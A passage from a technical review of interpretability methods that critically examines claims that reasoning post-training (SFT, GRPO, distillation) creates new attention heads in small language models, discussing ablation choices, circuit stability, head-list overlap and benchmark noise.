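The choice between zero and mean ablation raises a similar issue. Park and colleagues ran a pilot on a distilled reasoning model, in which mean ablation of five "reasoning" heads cut the score on a mathematics benchmark from about 60 to about 50, as did mean ablation of five base-model heads. They then chose zero ablation because it separated the two groups more clearly. Zero ablation is reasonable for testing complete removal, but some of the extra damage it does may be unrelated to reasoning and come from losing the heads' usual level of activity.

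The measure also affects which heads are found. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely, and measuring probability missed one of them. The swap had already cut the correct name's probability to an average of 0.03, so that head could hardly lower it further. Logits have no lower limit, and the logit difference detected both heads. It also cancels out the effect of any head that raises all names equally. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, but it counts every change in the output, including changes in wording unrelated to the task.

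### Variation between searches

Even with fixed settings, a new sample of prompts can give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew each dataset 100 times and repeated the search on GPT-2 small and two Llama-3.2 models with a billion parameters. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share only about 72% of their edges, even though they come from the same model.

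Part of this variation comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues scored edges in GPT-2 small by exact patching, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds noise. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found on resampled datasets have a mean overlap above 0.8.

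Their tests on the instruction-tuned Llama model show that faithfulness may do little to help choose between circuits. They used EAP-IG on a task about comparing years. When they replaced average activations with corrupted-prompt activations, the new circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.57 with the original. When they also combined edge scores by median instead of sum, the index fell to 0.09. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The circuits had only 10 to 28 edges, so a few borderline edges could change the index a lot, but equally faithful searches still produced almost entirely different circuits.

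The evidence on rephrased prompts is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, higher than after resampling. Wu and colleagues found that two groups of sentence templates for grammatical agreement had circuits in GPT-2 small that barely overlapped. Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which may hide such differences. Reasoning problems vary far more in form than these templates, so a single circuit for "mathematics" may be an average over several mechanisms.

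### Reasoning spreads over thousands of tokens

Researchers developed all these methods on tasks where the next token is the answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. If the experimenter scores the opening words, as Park and colleagues did when they built circuits from the beginnings of sampled responses, the search may find heads that influence whether the model starts with "Okay, so I have this problem" or "To determine". Such heads may affect the model's style without taking part in the mathematics. Using KL divergence makes this more likely because it counts changes in phrasing in full.

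Scoring heads by their effect on the final answer may mostly find copying heads, because the response usually contains the result by then and the model may only need to copy it. A head that helped choose a good strategy 2,000 tokens earlier affects the answer through the text the model wrote afterward. Ordinary patching keeps that text fixed, so it doesn't detect this effect.

One remedy is to give every run the same response and score selected tokens within it, such as the result of each calculation. This keeps positions aligned and lets the experimenter average over many tokens. However, the text may be likely under one checkpoint but unlikely under another, and the test still can't show how a head affects the choice of the next step.

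Another remedy is to ablate heads throughout generation and score the final answer. This captures effects at every stage, including those that reach the answer by changing the generated text, but the score also falls if the ablation only makes the model fail to follow the required format.

### Sequential patching on SVAMP

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to trace the signal through the reasoning steps. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model without specialised reasoning training, on 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. They used two prompts, one containing an example with worked steps and the other an example with only the answer. Both examples ended with the phrase "The answer is", which gave the two runs a common point for comparing predictions.

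For each token of the written reasoning, they inserted each head's output into the direct-answer run just after that phrase. Scanning one reasoning token took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a 5,000-token response would take about 41 hours even for this small model.

Patching any one head did not move the direct-answer run meaningfully towards the reasoning run. Dura and colleagues therefore grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the three most influential heads for each group, and patched all of them together. This moved the model's predictions substantially closer to those of the reasoning run. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it. The result with a different problem matters because reasoning about the same problem often contains the answer, which patching could copy over.

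They also ablated the selected heads during generation. These are the heads that brought the output distribution closest to that of the reasoning run. The counts below come from the percentages they reported.

| Heads set to zero | Correct with reasoning | Correct with direct answer | Correct on bare equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Selected by patching reasoning activations | 0 | 4 | 3 |
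| Selected by the same measure with random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The selected heads clearly matter more to written reasoning than heads chosen at random. But intervening on heads selected for their response to random activations did almost as much damage, which suggests that the method works partly because it finds heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Dura and colleagues also saw models lose the answer phrase, mix in details from the example and corrupt numbers. The fall from 11 to 3 on bare equations, where the model wrote no reasoning, suggests that many of these heads also contribute to ordinary arithmetic.

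## Comparing head lists before and after training

The simplest way to compare the lists of important heads from two checkpoints is to look for heads that appear only on the later list. Park and colleagues identify emergent heads this way, after keeping only the highest-ranked edges in each model. But a list reduces a continuous score to a yes or no, so two nearly identical checkpoints can look different.

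### A head that crosses the cut-off

Suppose an experimenter scores each head by the share of the logit difference that disappears when they ablate that head, and lists every head that scores above 0.050. Across repeated measurements with fresh prompts, a head's score has a standard deviation of about 0.006. These numbers are invented.

| Head | Score before | Score after | Result from the lists | Result from the scores |
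|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.048 | 0.052 | Emergent | No clear change |
| B | 0.052 | 0.047 | Lost | No clear change |
| C | 0.060 | 0.210 | Kept | Large rise |
| D | 0.003 | 0.180 | Emergent | Large rise from almost nothing |

Head A counts as emergent, although its score rose by only 0.004. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of 0.006 × √2, or about 0.0085, so measuring the same model twice would often produce a change this large. Head C's contribution more than tripled, as reweighting predicts, but comparing the lists does not show this because C is on both. Of the two emergent heads, only D is worth testing for a new function or recruitment.

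Heads near the cut-off can produce a lot of apparent change. If a head's true score is exactly at the cut-off in both checkpoints, its measured score is equally likely to fall above or below the cut-off each time. The head will look emergent a quarter of the time and lost another quarter. Twenty such heads would give about five apparently emergent heads and five apparently lost ones, even if training had changed nothing.

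The type of cut-off matters too. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, the logit gap between the right and wrong names more than tripled. If every head's contribution in logits also tripled, many heads would pass a fixed cut-off even though their share of the total had not changed. Wang, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the edges that score above the 95th percentile. However, a percentile or top-n rule fixes the number of edges kept, so when one edge drops out, another replaces it even if its own score has not changed.

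Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits identified in the same model from resampled data. They point out that the selection step can turn small fluctuations in score into large differences between circuits. Their two Llama models also gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. An overlap of 0.56 between a model before and after training would therefore be weak evidence of change, unless repeated searches on each checkpoint alone gave a clearly higher overlap.

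### Scores, repeated searches and random heads

Comparing the scores themselves is safer. The experimenter can run both checkpoints on the same prompts, calculate the change in every head's score, and resample the prompts to get a range for each change. In a model with 336 heads, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate applied to each head would flag about 17 heads even if nothing had changed. The experimenter therefore needs to use a stricter threshold or test the flagged heads again on new prompts.

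The wording of the prompts also has to match, or a change in wording could look like an effect of training. Wu and colleagues run a separate search for each sentence template, and they found almost no overlap between the circuits for some templates within one model.

Resampling prompts measures the noise in the search but not the randomness in training. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds may produce models that rely on different heads, and the only way to check is to repeat the training, which is expensive. If a head becomes important in only one run out of four, the recipe does not reliably make it important, though the head could still have a new function in that run.

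Experimenters also need to compare the heads they found with random ones, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits for six tasks in five models. For each circuit, they randomly chose the same number of heads and MLPs from outside it. Ablating the circuit usually did more damage than ablating the random set, so the circuits contained important components.

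But most of these components were not specific to the task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the beginning-of-text token.

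Two checkpoints can therefore share much of a circuit because both use the same general-purpose parts. This may be less of a problem for lists that contain only heads, since most of the shared parts in that model were MLPs, but a search on an unrelated task is still a useful control.

### How much overlap chance would produce

The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in the audit described below has 336 heads. If someone drew two lists of eight heads from it at random, the expected number in common would be

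8 × 8 / 336 ≈ 0.19

To find the probability of seven or more in common, hold the first list fixed. There are 8 × 328 = 2,624 ways to draw seven of its heads and one other head, and one way to draw all eight. Dividing by the number of possible lists gives

P(7 or more) = (2,624 + 1) / C(336, 8) ≈ 2,625 / (3.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³

or about 7 in 10 trillion. Having no heads in common is the usual result, with a probability of about 82%.

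This calculation only tests whether the two lists are unrelated, which nobody would expect of a model and its fine-tuned copy. Two other comparisons are more useful. Repeating the search on the starting checkpoint estimates the highest overlap the method can reach, and running it on another task indicates how much of the overlap comes from heads that matter regardless of the task.

### The context-grounding audit

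*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) compares nine training recipes applied to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It studies context grounding, which here means following the prompt when it contradicts something the model has memorised. For example, given "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", a grounded model would answer "Rome", while a model relying on memory would answer "Paris".

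They found 1,089 facts that the starting model could complete from memory, then tested every trained model on the same facts. The grounding score is the number of answers that follow the prompt, divided by the number that follow either the prompt or memory. The prompts were plain text, which avoids mistaking an effect of chat format for an effect of training.

Five recipes used GRPO. Four of these trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, and mainly rewarded correct answers. The fifth trained on conflicting facts and rewarded giving the answer in the prompt. Three others used SFT with different amounts of conflicting data, and the last used DPO on pairs of answers to questions with conflicting contexts.

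Gupta and Gupta ablated each of the 336 heads in turn to find the important ones. They did this in the starting model and in six of the trained models, then compared each model's top eight.

| Recipe | Change in grounding from 55.8%, in points | Starting model's top 8 heads recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for the answer | +1.1 | 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses evidence | +3.6 | 8 |
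| GRPO, added reward for citations | +0.4 | Not tested |
| GRPO, added reward for making use of the context | +1.8 | Not tested |
| GRPO on conflicting facts | +0.8 | Not tested |
| SFT without conflicts | +2.5 | 7 |
| SFT on a mixture | +4.4 | 7 |
| SFT mostly on conflicts | +6.2 | 7 |
| DPO | +8.7 | 7 |

Three further DPO runs with different seeds also recovered seven of the eight heads. One head slipping from eighth place to ninth would reduce the count to seven. SFT without conflicts also lost one head, so the loss does not seem to depend on how much grounding improved. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, all four trained versions that Gupta and Gupta tested recovered all eight.

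#### Checks on the head lists

Gupta and Gupta ran the same search on a task in which the model recalls facts from memory. None of the top eight heads for this task were among the conflict heads. Chance alone would usually produce no overlap, but the result does rule out the possibility that the search picks the same general-purpose heads for every task.

Ablating each set of heads on both tasks gives stronger evidence. Removing the conflict heads cut the logit difference on the conflict task by 6.76 and reversed the model's preference on 84% of prompts. On the recall task, it cut the difference by only 0.35 and reversed under 1% of preferences. Removing the recall heads changed the difference by 6.79 on the recall task and by 1.90 on the conflict task. Some effect on the conflict task is expected, since the memorised answer competes with the one in the prompt.

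However, the audit provides little evidence about what the shared heads do. Only one of the eight was among the top ten induction heads, and the two most important ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336 for induction. Copying by induction is therefore a poor explanation for most of the list. Gupta and Gupta did not compare what each head reads and writes before and after training, so a head could have stayed on the list while its function changed.

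#### A direction found before training

Gupta and Gupta also looked for a residual-stream signal that did not depend on any list of heads. Before training, they ran the model on conflict prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 21 of 28. They computed a grounding direction by averaging these recordings over prompts where the model followed the context and subtracting the average over prompts where it followed memory.

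They then calculated the direction again in four trained models. Its cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.915 to 0.984, where 1 means the two directions are identical. In a DPO run where grounding rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first 160 of 800 steps, the similarity was at least 0.968 at every checkpoint they measured.

Adding the direction to the starting model raised the share of answers that followed the context from 46.7% to 56.9%. The DPO model reached 75.9% on the same questions, so the direction recovered 35% of DPO's gain without any training. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. These results support the view that part of DPO's gain came from a signal the starting model already had, but they leave most of the gain unexplained.

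Subtracting the direction had a larger effect. The share fell to 42.5% in the DPO model and 26.7% in the model trained mostly on conflicts, compared with 70.1% and 67.2% after subtracting random directions. Both results are below the starting model's 46.7%, so the subtraction probably removed more than training had added, although the sets of questions differed slightly. The drop shows that the trained models still depend on this direction, but it is weaker evidence that a stronger signal along the direction caused the improvement.

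The researchers also used the direction to test groups of heads. Ablating the eight conflict heads reduced the signal along it by 0.638, more than any of 100 random sets of eight, which averaged 0.141. Another method had identified a separate group of late-layer components that seemed to write the signal. Ablating this group reduced the signal by 0.174, but about a third of the random sets reduced it at least as much. Without that comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the group for a second stage of the circuit.

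#### What the GRPO result can support

All eight original heads were found again after GRPO, but the models barely improved at grounding. The largest gain, 3.6 points, came from a single run, and the average over four seeds was 1.7 points with a confidence interval that included zero. The 8/8 overlap therefore shows that the circuit survived 200 steps of GRPO, but with so little improvement, it cannot show that the circuit supported a gain from reinforcement learning. The evidence that old heads can support improved behaviour comes from SFT and DPO.

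GRPO did improve performance on HotpotQA, the task it rewarded, raising the answer score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0.442 to 0.563. Repeating the head search on HotpotQA before and after training would have tested the question more directly, but Gupta and Gupta searched only for conflict and recall heads. They also did not search for heads in the model that they trained with GRPO on conflicting facts.

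Gupta and Gupta investigated why GRPO had so little effect on grounding. On 61.3% of the training questions, the rewards within a group varied too little to give the model a useful signal. Brief SFT on 200 examples raised the share of questions where at least one of eight attempts contained the context's answer from 38.0% to 45.3%. But the proportion of groups without a useful signal stayed at about 62%, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points of grounding. Gupta and Gupta cite other researchers who used RL to improve grounding by rewarding the use of evidence directly. A head search on one of those models would be a better test of whether an RL gain comes from heads that existed before training.

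### Head turnover during pretraining

The heads behind a behaviour can change during pretraining while the behaviour persists, so a low overlap does not by itself show that a model has a new ability. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares the first induction heads to appear in three models with those present at the end of pretraining, and reports a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 under different thresholds for counting a head as an induction head, so the turnover was not just an effect of one cut-off.

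Two models can have similar overlap scores even when their head lists changed in different ways. In the OLMo model, the circuit gained heads and lost none, and one of the new heads was just above the selectivity threshold, at 56 against 50. In the OLMoE model, the circuit also lost strong early heads. Counting additions and losses separately would show this difference.

A head can also leave the list and still contribute to induction. One OLMoE head's selectivity for induction fell from 156 to 1, but ablating it at the end of pretraining still cut accuracy on an induction test by 3.1 points, from a baseline of only 4–5%. The head had begun attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in induction. The Pythia heads that lost the pattern instead began attending mainly to the first token, and ablating them no longer hurt induction. The list was based on only one attention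 pattern, so it could not show whether a head had changed roles within the mechanism or left it.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, were more stable than heads. The leading head in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model changed, but the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement stayed high, at 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of pretraining. At step 18,000, 21 neurons at the subject's position were enough to account for at least half of the effect. All 21 had been in the larger group at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the group at the end. As training went on, the circuit's neurons increasingly worked through the new leading head instead of the old one.

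Head turnover during pretraining is not a guide to how much to expect from RL, however, because Pythia trained for 143,000 steps and the GRPO runs in the audit lasted 200. A closer baseline would be a similar amount of further training that does not target the behaviour. SFT without conflicts comes fairly close, and it changed one of the top eight heads.

### The unit of comparison

Comparisons of neurons can suggest much more change than comparisons of heads. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama and a Qwen model. For each version, they chose the 200 MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, then did the same with contrasting prompts for capital-city questions and for subject-verb agreement.

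Only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons in the instruction-tuned lists were also in the base lists. Their distribution across layers changed much less. In the Llama model, an average of 84% of the chosen neurons were in the last three layers before tuning and 85% afterward. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaced the individual neurons but preserved their overall arrangement.

The study does not report how much the neuron lists change when the prompts change but the model does not. This missing baseline could matter a lot, because some searches used as few as eight prompts of each kind. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits varied greatly from one prompt to another within a single model. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. Herring and colleagues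 averaged over prompts, which should reduce this variation, so the 4% does not directly estimate the noise in their lists.

The overlap was still far above chance. The Llama model has about 131,000 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 200 would share about 0.3 neurons on average, but the smallest overlap in the study was 17. The result is therefore consistent with both substantial continuity and substantial replacement. The neurons were also chosen for differences in activity, and a neuron can respond differently to two kinds of prompt without affecting the answer.

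The same training can therefore seem to preserve a mechanism at the level of layers but replace it at the level of neurons. In Pythia, the neurons were more stable than the heads. To claim that training created new reasoning heads, one has to compare the heads themselves and measure the noise at that level too.

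## The study that reports emergent reasoning heads

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the most direct case for new reasoning heads, because Park and colleagues compare attention heads before and after training. They conclude that post-training for reasoning produces new, functionally specialised heads, but they think GRPO mainly improves how a model uses the knowledge and pathways it already has.

### Models, training and prompt pairs

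Most of the experiments start from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba with 336 attention heads. Park and colleagues trained it with SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In separate runs, they trained it with GRPO, once on the same collection and once on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For GRPO, they sampled 16 answers to each question. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and built circuits for each.

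They also repeated both SFT and GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, compared Qwen3-8B's thinking and non-thinking modes, and examined two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, list Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting checkpoints of the distilled pair, so the before-and-after comparison uses the right models. But DeepSeek made both distilled models by SFT alone, so they are evidence about distillation, not reinforcement learning.

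To build a circuit, Park and colleagues gave the model a contest problem followed by the first words of an answer. For a trained model, the clean text used an opening typical of reasoning models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The corrupted text used one typical of the baseline, such as "To determine the molecular". For the baseline, they swapped the two. They scored the edges with EAP-IG using KL divergence, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, and simplified the result with a further threshold. A head is emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

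It isn't entirely clear which model the GRPO runs started from. Park and colleagues name Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the main text, but in the appendix they describe training the Instruct version. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes Alibaba's post-training for these models, which already included GRPO, so starting from the Instruct version would mean a second round of reinforcement learning. The baseline in the study scored 56.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which suggests that it was the base model. On a 500-problem MATH set, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the base model and 74.7% for the Instruct version.

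### Heads that stay and heads that come and go

On AIME 2024 problems, the baseline's circuit contained 56 heads. The distilled model's circuit kept about two-thirds of those heads and all of the baseline's MLPs, and added 32 other heads, mostly in the early and middle layers. The two circuits therefore share roughly 37 of the 88 heads that appear in either, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.42.

Park and colleagues found 34 emergent heads after their own SFT run, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half had appeared by step 100, and most of the 34 were still in the circuit at the last checkpoint. In Llama, many new heads also accumulated during SFT, but in the early and middle layers. Park and colleagues suggest the location differs because Llama was weaker at mathematics to begin with.

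The heads that joined during SFT did not make the Qwen model better at mathematics. When Park and colleagues compared the problems each checkpoint solved, they found that SFT had introduced more errors than successes. The trained model often replaced short algebra with long substitutions or unnecessary theory. A large number of emergent heads can therefore accompany a drop in performance, at least in this run.

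With GRPO, by contrast, new heads appeared in the circuit at one checkpoint and dropped out at a later one, and their number rose and fell with the reward for correct answers. Park and colleagues list 19 emergent heads for GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k and 20 for GRPO on GSM8K. They seem to have pooled many checkpoints to get these totals, since they also describe the circuit at step 2,500 of the OpenR1-Math-220k run as having a single emergent head. They interpret the pattern as a search in which training activates heads, evaluates them and prunes those that do not contribute to reward.

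But GRPO has no step that evaluates individual heads. It rewards whole answers and adjusts all the weights, so "search" describes the result, not a known mechanism. Heads near the cut-off would also appear and disappear between checkpoints, though that alone would not explain a link with reward. A third factor, such as a change in how the model begins its answers, might explain the link by affecting both curves. Park and colleagues did not repeat any training runs, so it is hard to tell how closely the curves would match in another run.

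After about step 500 of GRPO, many more heads joined Llama's circuit than had joined Qwen's, which also makes it harder to say that GRPO changes only a few heads. If this is because Llama was weaker at mathematics, the number of emergent heads depends on what the model could do before training as well as on the training method.

The same heads may emerge whatever the training. Park and colleagues print five examples from each list of emergent heads. L0H8 and L5H1 are among the five for SFT and for both GRPO runs, and L3H3 is among the five for SFT and for GRPO on GSM8K. Two sets of five drawn at random from the 280 heads outside the baseline's circuit would share only about 0.09 heads on average. Unless Park and colleagues chose the examples because they were shared, some heads seem prone to join the circuit after any further training. Heads just below the cut-off in the baseline would do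 this, as would heads that respond to the change of text.

#### A continuous measure of the change

Park and colleagues also compared scores instead of lists. They added up the absolute EAP-IG scores of the edges leaving each head and divided by the total for all heads, which gives the head's share of importance, I. The effect of training on the head is then

E = (I_after − I_before) / (I_after + I_before + ε)

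where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. E is close to 1 for a head that matters only after training and close to −1 for one that matters only before.

This measure still depends heavily on the threshold. In an invented example, a head whose share rises from 0.020 to 0.060 gets E = 0.5, while one whose share rises from 0 to 0.001 gets about 0.999, although its share grew by only a fortieth as much. Edges below the threshold contribute nothing to I, so a head that moves from just below it to just above it during training gets almost the highest possible score. Park and colleagues report that the heads with large effects broadly match the heads that appear often in the circuits. This agreement suggests that their calculations are consistent, but both results come from the same edge scores and threshold.

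They also compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its R1 distillation using sparse feature circuits, a method that splits activations into many features before scoring them. The distilled model relied more on attention in the first layer and on processing in the middle and late layers. This supports the view that distillation shifts importance between parts of the network, but the analysis didn't identify new head functions.

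### Different text for different models

The baseline's circuit and the trained model's circuit come from different clean text as well as different weights, so some of the emergent heads may just respond to the opening words.

One comparison in the study suggests that text alone can change a circuit substantially. Park and colleagues built two circuits for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME problems. One used text with an explicit marker for the start of reasoning, and the other used an answer sampled from the same model without the marker. The second circuit was more complex than both the first and the baseline's. Park and colleagues suggest that the model compensates for the missing reasoning by using more heads. The weights were identical, so training cannot account for the difference between the two circuits. By the same rule of comparison, the extra heads would count as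 emergent.

Differences in text might also help explain why SFT and distillation seem to add more heads than GRPO. In the sample answers, the SFT checkpoint opens with phrases like "Okay, let's try to figure out this problem", as R1 does. The GRPO checkpoint still writes numbered steps much like the baseline's. If the circuits partly reflect how an answer begins, methods that change the opening more should produce more emergent heads, even if they don't change the mathematics more. Park and colleagues could have checked this by rebuilding the baseline's circuit with the clean and corrupted texts swapped. Any "emergent" head that appeared in that circuit would have been in use before training.

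### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Qwen3-8B's two modes share one set of weights and provide a cleaner example of the same effect. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the chat template switches between the modes, and an empty reasoning block makes the model answer directly. Qwen3-8B learned both modes by distillation from larger Qwen3 models.

Park and colleagues found no heads that were exclusive to thinking mode, but many that appeared only when thinking was off. Yet thinking mode scored much higher on AIME 2024, with 80.0% against 30.0% with thinking off. So in the strongest reasoning model they studied, long reasoning did not depend on any detectable set of dedicated heads. However, the circuits cover only the opening of each answer and would miss heads that matter later.

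They then intervened on five to ten of the heads that appeared only in the non-thinking circuits. In the table below, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an American mathematics contest that is easier than AIME.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
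| Thinking off, heads set to zero | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, heads halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

Park and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that the extra heads confuse the model. Setting the heads to zero gained two of the 30 problems on each AIME contest, while thinking mode solves 15 more than non-thinking mode on the 2024 contest. Halving the heads lowered the AIME 2024 score and raised the AIME 2025 score, as one might expect from noise, since the two contests test the same skills. AMC scores fell under both interventions.

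Park and colleagues also sampled up to 64 answers per problem. The intact model had a slight advantage in pass@k as k increased. They also measured success@k, the share of problems solved within the first k answers, which they take to measure efficiency as distinct from overall capability. On this measure, the ablated model, with the heads set to zero, did better for k of 1 or 2 and then fell behind. But the two measures have the same expected value when answers are sampled independently. Pass@k averages over every way of choosing k answers from the pool, while success@k uses only the first k. If the ablated model leads on success@k but not on pass@k, the likely cause is the order in which the answers were sampled.

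### Removing heads from the distilled models

The most important test is whether removing the emergent heads from a trained model damages its reasoning. Park and colleagues ran this test on the two distilled models by setting groups of about five to ten heads to zero. For comparison, they also removed heads that appeared only in the baseline's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

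| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | Baseline heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled, 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | Reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | Baseline heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
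| | Trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

#### How much of this is noise

In the smaller model, removing the reasoning heads lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, which Park and colleagues give as an example of consistent degradation. The difference is one problem out of 30, eight correct instead of nine. They report averaging pass@1 over several answers per problem, but every AIME score in this table corresponds to a whole number of correct problems. Averages over several answers would rarely all be whole numbers, so each score probably reflects one attempt per problem.

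Scores from single attempts on AIME are very noisy. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model ten times, changing only the random seed, and got an average score of 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or about 6.8 points, which is twice the drop that followed the ablation. The 10-point drop on AIME 2025 is larger, but the standard deviation across seeds there was 5.2 points, so the drop is only about 1.4 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

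In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. This is probably because the intact model had an unlucky run, rather than because the heads impair reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an average of 52.3% for the intact model over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. The 40.0% score is almost two standard deviations below that average, while all three ablated versions scored close to the average. The evaluation settings differed somewhat, but the simplest explanation is that none of the three ablations had much effect on the larger model's AIME score.

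#### The comparison with other heads

The comparison with the baseline's heads is a bigger problem for the claim that the reasoning heads are specialised. The baseline heads were in the circuit before distillation but not afterward, so removing them from the distilled model should do little. In the smaller model, removing them did less damage than removing the reasoning heads on the two AIME contests, but more on AMC and GPQA. The AMC scores correspond to 55 correct answers out of 83 for the intact model, 49 without the reasoning heads and 44 without the baseline heads. The GPQA score fell by 1.5 points without the reasoning heads and by 6.5 without the baseline heads.

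The distilled model therefore still relied on the heads that had left its circuit at least as much as on those that had joined it. The pilot with mean ablation, which used groups of equal size, did not separate the groups any better.

The results for trivia heads show how easily zero ablation can break a model. Without them, the smaller model got nothing right on any benchmark. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that could not reason but still gave answers would get about a quarter right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the model could no longer produce usable answers. (Even the intact model's 18.6% is below the guessing rate, so GPQA may partly measure whether this model finishes its answers in the required form.) At least one of the trivia heads probably does something that every task needs, like the general-purpose components that Li and Subramani found in circuits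 for unrelated tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing trivia heads had little effect.

Park and colleagues did not ablate random groups of heads, and they give no error bars. Without random groups for comparison, we cannot tell whether the loss of six AMC answers is larger than ablating any five to ten heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model would cause.

#### The same test before distillation

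They ran the same kind of ablation on the undistilled Qwen2.5-Math models. If training gave a head a new function, removing that head before training should have little effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the reasoning heads lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 9.0% and the AMC score from 38.5% to 35.6%. Removing the baseline heads lowered the scores to 8.3% and 34.2%.

Park and colleagues argue that losing its own baseline heads hurts the undistilled model more than losing the reasoning heads, the reverse of what happened after distillation. They take this to confirm that the heads are specific functional units. But the gaps are only 0.7 and 1.4 points. On GPQA the order is reversed, with the model scoring 7.8% without the reasoning heads and 9.8% without the baseline heads, and on AIME 2025 the scores are nearly identical. In the undistilled 7-billion-parameter model,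 removing either group raised the AMC score from 32.5% to 43.3%. These data don't show a clear reversal after distillation. If anything, the smaller model seems to have made some use of the reasoning heads before distillation.

### Scaling heads up and down in the baseline

Park and colleagues tested the SFT and GRPO heads in the baseline model by multiplying the heads' outputs by 1.3, 0.5 or zero and measuring the effect on three benchmarks. The GRPO heads in the table come from the circuit after 100 steps of training on GSM8K.

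| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| SFT heads × 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SFT heads × 1.3 | 0.00 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.33 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.33 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

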